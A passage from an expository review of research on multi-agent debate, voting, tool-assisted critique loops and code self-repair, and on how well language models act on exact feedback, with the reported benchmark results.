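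Take a question with two possible answers and give every agent weights of 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one, so that its belief is 0.6. Five agents produce three right answers on average, and the expected new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), still 0.6. In a single debate it could be anything from 0.3, if all five are wrong, to 0.8, if all five are right. A vote does better without changing any beliefs. The chance that at least three of five independent answers are right is

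10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

The theorem is about an individual agent's belief, not the vote at the end of the debate. In this example, one round of debate lowers that vote's accuracy from 68.3% to 66.7%. All five agents have added the same counts to their weights, so an unlucky first round misleads them all.

Voting also has a weakness, because it amplifies whichever answer is more likely, even when that answer is wrong. If each agent were right with probability 0.4, a majority vote of five would be right only 31.7% of the time.

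### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees. Identical agents that all see each other meet this condition, and so does a single agent that rereads its own answer. The condition can fail when each agent sees only its neighbours in a ring, although Choi and colleagues found little drift when they tested such a debate.

A much stronger assumption is that agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them. A complete proof and a lucky guess count equally, and an agent that notices a mistake in another's working cannot give that answer less weight. Neutrality follows from this assumption in a few lines of algebra, so the theorem can explain a result in which debate brings no gain, but it cannot establish that language models must produce one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*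 (2026) discusses this theorem alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and others, who model debate as inference about hidden concepts and give conditions under which debate can beat the first vote.

Measurements only partly fit the theorem. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents and call the results "essentially flat". Qwen's accuracy on everyday knowledge went from 82.3% in round 1 to 83.4% in round 5, but debate made it less accurate on formal logic and arithmetic. On formal logic, its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over the same rounds. On arithmetic, it was already down to 54.0% in round 1, compared with 81.4% for a model working alone.

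Neutrality means that debate spoils right answers as often as it fixes wrong ones. Choi and colleagues prevented the damage with an oracle that locked in an agent's answer as soon as it was right, and Qwen's average reached 82.9% in a five-round debate. They also tried rules that need no oracle, such as keeping an answer that matches the majority. With these rules, two-round debate reached about 76.3%, just short of the plain vote.

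### Adding confidence, variety and training

Weighting answers unequally might remove the neutrality, if equal weighting causes it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, had agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and weighted each answer accordingly in the mathematical model. They prove that expected belief in the right answer then rises if more confident answers are more often right. In the five-agent example, if a right answer has a weight of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.6, expected belief rises from 0.60 to about 0.63 in one round. It would fall if agents were more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

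Language models are often confident when wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs on questions with known answers, rewarding them for accuracy and for confidence that matched it. They also drew ten responses before each debate and kept five that included as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance of having at least one correct answer among the five from 79.2% to 91.0%.

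With both changes, Qwen averaged 75.1% over the eight reported scores, compared with 72.6% for a majority vote. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.6%, compared with 68.1%. Much of this gain did not come from debate alone, because the agents also had extra training and a larger pool of first answers. A fairer comparison is with agents that had the same varied first answers and the same training to combine answers, but no reward for confidence. They averaged 73.1% with Qwen and 69.3% with Llama, so the confidence reward added 2.0 and 1.3 points.

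*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds private critique to the model. After reading the other answers, an agent not only counts them but also adjusts its weights by its own judgement of them. If this adjustment puts more weight on the right answer than the agent's current belief would, its expected belief in that answer rises. The gain shrinks with each round because the accumulated weights become harder to shift.

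To improve that judgement, they sampled several solutions to a mathematics problem, showed the model two of them, and rewarded it if its next answer was correct. The most effective version usually paired the two most common answers. Before this training, one round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B lowered average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 54.2% to 53.6%. After the training, a round of debate raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.6%.

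This is the clearest evidence that agents can learn to use each other's reasoning. It doesn't settle whether debate is the best use of the computation, because the debate generated ten answers and the vote five. On the competition tests AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, the same trained model scored higher with a vote of 32 answers (93.6% and 43.4%) than with debate (88.0% and 37.9%). Both studies also based the reward on known answers, so a grounding signal shaped the agents before any debate began.

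### When a debate corrects the vote

A program could save debate for the questions where it is likely to help. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested whether disagreement among three votes identifies those questions. In the debates, two agents criticised and revised each other's answers, and a moderator gave the verdict. Debate and voting were each limited to 960 generated tokens per question, although debate used more of its allowance. On 300 questions that require combining several facts, debate beat the vote for Llama-3.1-8B (43.7% to 40.3%) but not for Ministral 3 8B (47.0% to 49.0%).

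| Llama's three votes | Questions | Vote right | Corrected by debate | Spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| Two to one | 99 | 43 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 12 | 16 | 2 |

Debate corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers in every row. It produced a net gain only where all three votes differed, mainly because there were few right answers there for it to spoil. Disagreement among the votes therefore indicates where debate is safe, but relying on it would miss many questions that debate would correct. According to the paper's abstract, 66% of helpful debates followed a unanimous wrong vote. The counts for Llama give 36% (17 of 47), and reach 66% only if two-to-one votes are included.

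Using debate only when all three votes differed raised accuracy by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral over the better of the two methods. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Debate is also limited by the answers it starts with. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate does not always behave like a martingale, and that its gains correlate with the room for improvement provided by correct answers among the initial proposals. An agent can also work out a new answer during the debate, but choosing a good one already proposed is presumably easier.

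### Partners from different model families

Copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, which is a reason to bring in a model from another developer. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the cost of shared mistakes. If ρ is the highest correlation between two agents' answers, then in their bound on voting error, N agents are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five agents count as 1.7, and no number of agents counts as more than two. Debate can raise ρ as it goes on, because the agents read increasingly similar texts. A partner with different training might lower it.

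The formula assumes that all agents are equally accurate, though. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and its two partners are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of the three is right 86.8% of the time, so the strongest model would do better alone. Similarly, a critic from another model family may catch errors that the generator misses but may also argue against right answers.

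Several experiments with varied agents do not settle the matter, because the agents are variants of one model. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, such as mathematician and lawyer. The vote still scored higher on GSM8K (93.7% to 89.0%), while debate scored higher in medicine (84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions). Kaesberg and colleagues also used a single base model within each discussion, and *When Debate Helps* created different agents by adding random noise to one model's weights.

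In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for uniform teams. This is the best sign that variety helps, but the figures do not count the correct majorities that teams overturned. *HCP-MAD* (2026), a debate system designed for heterogeneous agents, scored 54.0% on the science test GPQA, compared with 52.5% for a simple vote of independent agents. The two methods used the same models and differed in how the agents reached a decision. Neither result measures how often models from different families give the same wrong answer, which is needed to estimate ρ for a mixed pair.

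## Checking with search and program tests

Models that only debate each other have no information beyond what they already know, but a search engine or program interpreter can supply more. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, built a critique loop around such tools. One model writes the answer, the critique and the revision. While writing the critique, it can query Google or run its program in a Python interpreter, and the text that comes back becomes part of the critique. No weights change and the critic receives no reward. A few worked examples in the prompt show the model how to use the tool.

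### One question through the loop

HotpotQA is a test whose questions require combining facts from several pages. For one question, the model had to name the screenwriter with credits for "Evolution" who co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Tea Leoni. It first gave the film as "The Family Man" and the writer as David Diamond. The loop then went through four steps.

1. The model checked that the answer was of the right kind. The question asks for a name, and David Diamond is a name.
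2. It searched for the question. The search returned an excerpt from Wikipedia's article on David Weissman, which credits Diamond and Weissman, along with Don Jakoby, with the screenplay of "Evolution".
3. It searched for its own claim about Diamond and found a page about his writing partnership with Weissman. From this it concluded that the two had written "The Family Man" together.
4. It judged that the answer needed major revision and changed it to David Weissman, the benchmark's reference answer.

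The evidence links both men to both films, so Diamond was as good an answer as Weissman. But the benchmark lists only Weissman, so the change counted as a correction. Gou and colleagues examined a sample of cases from this test by hand and attributed 49% of the remaining errors to reference answers that were ambiguous, wrong or out of date.

The search tool opens only the top result and extracts at most 400 characters from it. The model may use the tool up to seven times and revise its answer up to three times. The search engine never checks the answer itself, so the model has to decide what the excerpts imply.

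In mathematics, the model writes a Python program, and the interpreter returns either an error message or the computed value. One problem asks how many guests would make two party venues cost the same, if the first costs $200 plus $5 of food per guest and the second costs $25 per guest with food included. The first program crashed. The second ran without error and returned 6.67, so the model had to notice in its critique that the number of guests must be whole. The third returned 10, which is correct.

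### What remains without the tool

To measure how much the tools contributed, Gou and colleagues ran the same loop without them. The model wrote its own "evidence" for factual questions instead of using search results, and the critique for mathematics problems no longer included the interpreter's output. AmbigNQ and TriviaQA test general knowledge, while SVAMP and TabMWP, like GSM8K, contain mathematics problems.

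| ChatGPT, correct answers (%) | First answer | Loop without tool | Loop with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

On the factual questions, the loop raised scores by an average of 6.7 points with search and 1.5 without it. In mathematics, it raised them by 7.0 points with the interpreter and 5.5 without, so most of the improvement came from rewriting the program rather than seeing its output. Results for text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, were less consistent. On GSM8K, it gained a point or two with the interpreter and lost 1.8 points without it, but on TabMWP it gained at least 20 points either way.

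The GSM8K errors help explain why the interpreter mattered so little. Of ChatGPT's 363 wrong programs, only 21 had syntax or runtime errors. Another 61 returned an unreasonable value, such as a negative one where that was impossible, and the other 281 ran normally and returned a plausible wrong number. The loop repaired 117 programs, including 75 that had returned plausible numbers. It also made 41 of the 956 correct programs wrong. In the terms used earlier for self-correction, the repair rate was 32.2% and the damage rate 4.3%, a ratio of 7.5. At a starting accuracy of 72.5%, any ratio above 2.6 raises accuracy.

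Search more clearly improved the critic's verdicts. ChatGPT judged its own HotpotQA answers correctly 76.5% of the time with search and 54.0% from memory. On TriviaQA, it was correct 88.2% of the time with search and 83.8% from memory. The memory score was lower than the 86.4% it would have got by calling every answer right.

Gou and colleagues also tried to make continuations of a text less offensive. They used Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, and gave the model the highest-scoring type of toxicity, such as insult, as feedback. Without revision, at least one of ChatGPT's 25 continuations scored above 50% for 19.2% of prompts. The loop reduced this share to 4.0% when it used Perspective's scores, but raised it to 22.3% when it used ChatGPT's own. Perspective also supplied the final measurement, so the experiment shows that the loop can lower Perspective's score,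 but not necessarily that people would find the text less offensive.

### Selecting an attempt and informing the next one

A test can improve results by picking out a correct attempt from several or by giving the generator information to use in its next attempt. Only the second use requires a critique. A loop that stops as soon as the tests pass uses them in both ways, so its success rate alone can't show whether the critique helped.

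Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 30% of attempts and a perfect test recognises a correct program. If the model makes five independent attempts without seeing any feedback, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

Now let the model write one program and revise it up to four times, with each revision having probability q of succeeding. The chance of success is

1 − 0.7(1 − q)⁴

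The loop's success rate exceeds 83% only if q is above 0.3, meaning that a revision succeeds more often than a fresh attempt. With q = 0.4 the loop reaches 91%. With q = 0.2 it reaches 71%, which is well above 30% but lower than the user would get by discarding each failed program and starting again.

Critiques also take computation. If writing one takes as much as writing a program, the computation for five programs is enough for one program, two critiques and two revisions. Each revision must then succeed at least 51% of the time to match the five fresh attempts.

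The 83% figure is correct only if every problem has the same 30% success rate. If the model always solves three problems in ten and never solves the rest, five attempts per problem still solve only 30%. A fair comparison therefore requires actually running repeated sampling on the same problems.

Gou and colleagues compared revising answers with writing new ones on factual questions. The model either used search to revise only the answers an oracle marked wrong, or wrote several new answers without search, from which the oracle kept the best. Revision scored 3.3 points higher on average for ChatGPT and 4.5 for text-davinci-003, but 3.5 points lower for Llama-2 13B. Because only revision used search, its advantage for the two OpenAI models may come as much from the retrieved facts as from the critique.

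### Repairing code at equal budget

Programming allows a cleaner comparison, because the same tests can check both fresh attempts and revisions. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, used Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder APPS. In their loop, a model writes a program and the tests run. If the program fails, the model receives the error message or an input that gave the wrong output, explains what went wrong, and then writes a repaired program.

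Olausson and colleagues compared repair loops with independent attempts that produced the same total number of programs. With n first programs and m repairs of each, the total is n + nm. On APPS, GPT-4 did best with many first programs and few repairs of each. Ten first programs with one repair each gave a pass rate 5% higher, in relative terms, than 20 independent programs. Two first programs with ten repairs each gave a pass rate 3% lower than 22 independent programs. They suggest that a larger and more varied set of first programs is more likely to include one that is close to correct.

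The largest gain for GPT-4 was 8%. GPT-3.5 gained very little on APPS overall, and only with many first programs, but it gained up to 34% on the competition-level problems. Code Llama, a smaller open model, gained up to 10% on HumanEval. Counting programs slightly favours repair because it leaves out the explanations, but a second analysis that counted all generated tokens showed the same overall trends.

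Better explanations helped much more. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's mistakes, GPT-3.5's repairs did better than both self-repair and fresh attempts at every budget. Code Llama also improved with explanations from either GPT model. However, the budget counted only programs, and a user who pays for GPT-4's explanations could have GPT-4 write the program instead.

Olausson and colleagues then recruited 16 people to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. Each program received two human explanations and two from GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs for each explanation.

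| Repairs that passed the tests (%) | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4's explanation | 42.6 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 33.3 |
| With a human explanation | 62.2 | 45.7 | 14.7 | 52.6 |

Only two of the 80 explanations people wrote contained pseudocode or blocks of Python, so they weren't simply writing the solution. Seven of the 80 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 32 of GPT-4's. People also said when they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. The tests and the model writing the repairs were the same in both conditions, so the difference in results must come from the content of the explanations. The experiment did not record how long people took or compare their help with a larger number of fresh attempts.

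### How much detail should a checker give?

Even with a reliable test, Olausson and colleagues still relied on a model or a person to explain the failure. Some problems allow a program to do both jobs. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 four kinds of problem for which a program can verify a solution and point out errors:

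- Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier.
- Graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours.
- Blocksworld, which asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the names of the actions and objects in Blocksworld.

Depending on the experiment, the checker reported only that the answer was wrong, identified the first error, or listed every error. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and each new prompt included all its previous attempts and the feedback on them. For comparison, GPT-4 also answered the original prompt 15 or 25 times, and the checker picked out any correct solution.

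| Problems solved out of 100 | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checker reports only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker reports first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker reports all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

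GPT-4 did badly as its own checker in graph colouring because it rejected nearly everything. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. In Blocksworld, it rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans, and self-checking gave better results than a single attempt.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. This fits graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, where more detail brought no gain, but not Blocksworld, where reporting the first error solved 27 more problems than reporting only "wrong" and 15 more than 25 fresh attempts. This may be because GPT-4 could relate an error message about stacking blocks to what it already knew, which the disguised names in Mystery Blocksworld prevented. In Game of 24, feedback beat 15 fresh attempts but not 25. The comparison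 with 25 may be fairer because fresh prompts, unlike feedback prompts, don't grow with each round.

In Blocksworld, repeated sampling also solved far fewer problems than the simple formula predicts. If every problem had a 40% chance of success, 15 independent attempts would solve more than 99% of them, but GPT-4 solved 68%. Some problems were evidently much harder for it than others, and information about errors may help most on those. Majority voting, which needs no checker, hardly improved on a single attempt. In Game of 24, a vote over 15 answers solved 6% of the problems, compared with 28% when the checker chose the answer.

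All these comparisons used models from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how much critique adds for current ones. Newer models may make better use of an error message, and Tayal and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can train them to do so. But newer models would also succeed more often with fresh attempts. Olausson and colleagues found that the success rates of repair and fresh attempts tend to rise together, which made it hard to predict where repair would be worthwhile.

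### When the check is wrong

So far the tests have been perfect, but a test can also accept wrong programs. Suppose it passes every correct program and one wrong program in five. With a model that is right 30% of the time, the chance that a program which passes is correct is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.68

A user who takes the first program that passes now gets a correct one within five attempts 64% of the time, instead of 83%. More attempts can't raise this above 68%, because they also give wrong programs more chances to pass.

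Tests written by a model carry this risk, since a model that misreads a problem may build the same mistake into both the program and the test. Gou and colleagues describe a failure that shows how this could happen. In a dance class, 20% of the students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model's program subtracted 20 and 25 from 100 and returned 55%. The correct answer is 60%, because the jazz students are a quarter of the remaining 80%. In its critique, the model went through the program line by line and approved it, but then wrote a new program anyway, which returned 60. If a test had been based on the first program's misreading, its expected answer would have been 55, and a correct program would have failed it.

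Tests that people have relied on for years can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems that uses tests to judge models' fixes. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among problems that models usually solve, but the flawed problems found in the audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. Such tests make a model look worse than it is on a benchmark, and in a critique loop they would send a correct program back for repair with misleading feedback.

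Retrieved pages can mislead in a similar way. When asked for the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, the model in the *CRITIC* loop first named Darryl Keen. One search showed that he had retired in July 2021, and another found his successor, Alex Woodman. If the top result had been an older page that still listed Keen, the model would have had a source for its outdated answer and little reason to search again. The benchmark still listed Keen and marked the updated answer wrong, although it gave both names with their dates. Sometimes a search finds nothing useful. In another example, the model first claimed that Americans won 22 of the 23 track and field titles at the 1904 Olympics, then withdrew the answer for lack of evidence. The benchmark gave no credit for withdrawing the false claim, because the reference answer was 21.

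A critic can also go wrong when the source is right. One awkwardly worded question was about the city where the Tennessee Volunteers football team's conference is based. The model correctly answered Birmingham, and its search confirmed that the Southeastern Conference is headquartered there. It then decided that the question was about where the team plays and changed its answer to Knoxville. According to Tayal and colleagues, tool-based critique mainly fails in this general way, with the model receiving accurate output but misjudging what caused the problem. Newer models still differ widely in how well they act on accurate feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues found success rates from 17.4% to 99.8%.

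## When the feedback is exact and the revision still fails

A revision can fail because the critique was wrong or incomplete, or because the model did not act on it properly. Jiang and colleagues ruled out the first explanation. In their experiment, a program checks each draft against fixed rules and lists every remaining violation. The same rules determine whether the draft succeeds. The model can revise up to eight times, and its earlier drafts and the reports on them stay in the prompt.

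The rules fall into three families, with 480 cases each. Exact-length tasks require a given number of words, between 10 and 500, and three to five specified words or phrases. Wording tasks require particular words, sometimes at a set position or at the end of a sentence. Composition tasks fix the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence. The table covers eight of the 19 models.

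| Tasks passed (%) | Length, first draft | Length, final | Wording, final | Composition, final | Mean of finals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
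| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The mean scores include tasks that a model passed on its first draft. Qwen3 1.7B averaged 16.3% before any feedback and gained about one point from eight rounds of exact reports. GPT-5.6 Sol started at 57.9%. The exact-length tasks show the effect of revision more clearly, because hardly any first drafts pass. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 14B both started at 2.3% on those tasks and finished more than 70 points apart.

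Success on one kind of rule poorly predicts success on another. Llama 3.1 70B scored 45 points higher than Qwen3.7 Plus on length rules but 22 points lower on wording rules.

### Identical drafts, different revisers

Even when two models rarely pass on the first draft, one model's drafts may be closer to passing. To test revising separately from drafting, Jiang and colleagues had pairs of models revise the same drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. They paired Llama 3.1 8B with each of three other local models. In each pair, both models revised Llama's drafts and then the other model's.

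| Final success (%) | Llama's drafts: Llama revises | Llama's drafts: other model revises | Other model's drafts: Llama revises | Other model's drafts: it revises its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2 | 17.1 | 84.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2 | 33.8 | 81.2 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2 | 12.9 | 85.4 | 8.3 |

Better first drafts can't explain Llama's lead of 42.5 to 77.1 points. Llama did somewhat better with the other models' drafts than with its own, although the differences between sources of drafts were not statistically significant.

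The test does not completely isolate the effect of the weights, because each model received the conversation in its own chat format. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.1 8B passed 79.0% of the exact-length tasks in its native format but only 47.7% in plain text.

### A draft that is 20 words too long

Suppose the target is 100 words and the first draft has 120, including all the required phrases. The report gives the current count, the target and the instruction to delete 20 words. In the paper's notation, the error is d = 120 − 100 = 20 and the requested change is c = −20. The model cuts only 8 words, so the actual change is a = −8 and the new error is d + a = 12.

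| Draft | Words | Report | Model's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 120 | Delete 20 | Cuts 8 |
| Revision 1 | 112 | Delete 12 | Returns the same text |
| Revision 2 | 112 | Delete 12 | Returns the same text |
| Revision 3 | 112 | Delete 12 | … |

Cutting too little would not matter much if the model kept revising. A model with a 100-word target that always made 40% of the requested cut, rounded to whole words, would go from 120 words to 112, 107, 104, 102 and 101. It would then stop one word over the target, because 40% of one word rounds to zero. To hit an exact target, a model must therefore respond well to small requests as well as large ones.

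Jiang and colleagues measured these responses. They held a draft fixed, varied the target so that the report asked for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer, and recorded the median change in length for each request. The response curves were similar on two separate sets of texts. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request between 10 words fewer and 20 words more. This model would typically cut something from the 120-word draft but could then stall, as in the example.

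The next table shows the share of single revisions on 48 texts that fell into each category. "Base" models have had no training to follow instructions. The categories can overlap, since a model that deletes 50 words when asked to delete 10 moves in the right direction but ends up further from the target length.

| Single revisions (%) | Right direction | Word count unchanged | Error grew |
|---|---|---|---|
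| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 30.7 | 46.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 39.1 | 35.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3 8B Instruct | 47.4 | 49.8 | 14.2 |

The instruction-tuned Llama usually edits in the right direction. The instruction-tuned Qwen makes fewer harmful edits than its base version, partly because it more often leaves the length unchanged. It does seem to register the request, since a simple statistical readout of its internal activity just before it wrote correctly identified whether the draft was too long or too short in 88.0% of cases. The feedback states the direction in words, so this result is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes.

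Good individual revisions are not enough either. Gemma 2 9B's median length changes came fairly close to the requested ones in both directions, yet it passed only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks. The curves are also of limited use for predicting edits in full eight-round runs. Using each model's own curve instead of a shared one reduced the average prediction error from 17.45 words to 15.54, but for six of the nine models tested, predicting no change in length was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

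### Going back to an earlier draft

Most failed runs contained a draft that exactly matched an earlier one. The share was 84.8% for length, 78.7% for wording and 90.2% for composition. In each family, about half or more of the failures ended with three identical drafts in a row, like the 112-word text above. Others alternated among two to four versions.

Runs that keep repeating drafts are less likely to succeed later. Among exact-length runs still unsuccessful after four revisions, Jiang and colleagues estimate that the odds of later success were about 95% lower if every draft so far was a repeat than if none was. The estimate adjusts for the current error and several other differences, but it doesn't show that repetition causes failure. More rounds seldom help. When Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs to 32 revisions, 12 succeeded, 10 of which were Llama's, and 19 ran out of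 room in the prompt.

One possible cause is that the prompt fills up with failed drafts. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how a recorded failure changes the probability that a model repeats the same action, using very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) on tool calls and program repair. With four candidate actions, adding a failed attempt and its error message to the prompt raised the probability of that action from 0.06 to 0.54. The presence of the failed text accounted for 83% of the rise, whatever the message said about it. Telling the model not to repeat itself didn't help, but replacing the failed call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

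If old drafts encourage repetition, removing them should help. Jiang and colleagues took runs that had just repeated a draft and continued each one twice, once with the full history and once with only the task, the current draft and its report. On exact-length tasks, removing the history made Llama 3.1 8B 42 points more likely to write something new at the next step, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more likely. Final success rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. Llama's gain is also uncertain, since it falls just short of the usual significance threshold in one statistical test (p = 0.064).

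On the other tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition more likely. Part of the reason is that when the first revision repeats the first draft, deleting the history recreates the prompt that led to the repeat. This happened in 209 of 868 cases, and in 199 of them the model wrote the same text again. Gumaan found the same problem with deleting a failed call and retrying.

### Rules about form

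A paragraph of exactly 100 words can be false or incoherent and still pass these checks. To examine this, Jiang and colleagues added stricter conditions to the exact-length tasks for Llama 3.1 70B. Its success rate stayed at 85% when the text also had to keep all the relevant names, but fell to 42% when an automatic measure of contradiction between neighbouring sentences was not allowed to rise. This last condition is harsh, because even a tiny rise counts as failure.

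The tasks also test a model's ability to count, not just its willingness to follow a report. To delete exactly 12 words, a model has to keep count without a tool, and the local models ran with reasoning mode off where the software allowed it. Some of the low scores may reflect poor counting, and the same models might do better if they could reason first or call a word counter.

By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about three tasks in 1,440 and Claude Opus 5 about 15. Frontier models can act on exact reports of this kind, but even they needed several attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 32.4% of the exact-length tasks after one revision and 96.0% after four. The wide gaps among the other models are evidence that using feedback is a separate skill, which a model's size or first-draft success does not reliably predict.

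### Critiques written with the answer in view

A year earlier, *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a similar question using tasks with right and wrong answers. One model answered a question, and a second, GPT-4.1 mini, criticised each wrong answer. The critic saw the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. It had to explain the mistake without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if the critic included it. The first model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all earlier attempts and critiques in the prompt. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, science questions, trivia and multiplication.

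Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of an ideal model that took in all the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below this target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a science test. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, so reasoning before answering did not remove the problem.

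Detailed critiques raised Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy to 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would reach 100% after three more attempts. Llama-4-Maverick reached about 86% after ten rounds of being told only that it was wrong. Models often kept choosing the same one or two options.

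Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify why Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, still got some questions wrong. Depending on the task, o4-mini labelled between 62.8% and 100% of these errors as failures to follow good feedback, and up to 30.8% as results of poor feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels they checked.

Some of the "good feedback" may not have been very good. One question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Llama-4-Scout chose wheat. According to the critique, it had overlooked an earlier crop, but the critique included no facts about the other three options. The model chose wheat again, and the paper counts this as resistance. The model should have changed its answer, but the critique gave it little help in choosing another. Inability can also be mistaken for resistance. No model passed 20% on a task that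 applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, perhaps because none could carry out the steps reliably.

Confidence seems to play a part. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by final answer and computed the entropy

H = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability of group i. H is zero if the model always gives the same answer. Where it was low, feedback corrected almost none of the initial errors, and where it was higher, feedback corrected 40% to 80%. But the prompt for these samples already contained the feedback. A model that still gives one answer 50 times may simply be one that has ignored the critique, so low entropy could be a symptom of resistance as much as a cause.

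Asking the models whether they understood the feedback was no use as a test, because they answered yes more than 95% of the time, including when their revisions ignored it. Discarding answers that a model had already tried improved accuracy, but not enough to reach the target.

### Finding a fault and acting on it

These results suggest that a critique loop can fail either because the generator's mistake goes unnoticed or because the generator doesn't fix it after it is pointed out. *RefineBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 problems in 11 fields, compares the two situations. Most models gained little from five rounds of revising on their own but improved significantly when they were told what to fix.

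*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports how often a large and a small model repaired answers with planted faults. Without feedback, the large model succeeded in 86.3% of cases and the small one in 42.7%. With feedback that named the fault, the rates rose to 95.6% and 77.9%, narrowing the gap from 43.6 points to 17.7. The remaining gap is more likely to come from differences in carrying out the repair than in finding the fault.

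The distinction matters when choosing a generator. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to score a model: whether any of five independent attempts succeeds, and whether the model succeeds within five successive attempts with feedback after each failure. On the programming test HumanEval Pro, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart on independent attempts and 51.7 points apart with feedback. On AdvancedIF, a test of complex instructions, feedback narrowed the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7. Some models resubmitted a failed attempt unchanged. Others fixed everything the feedback mentioned but broke a requirement they had met before.

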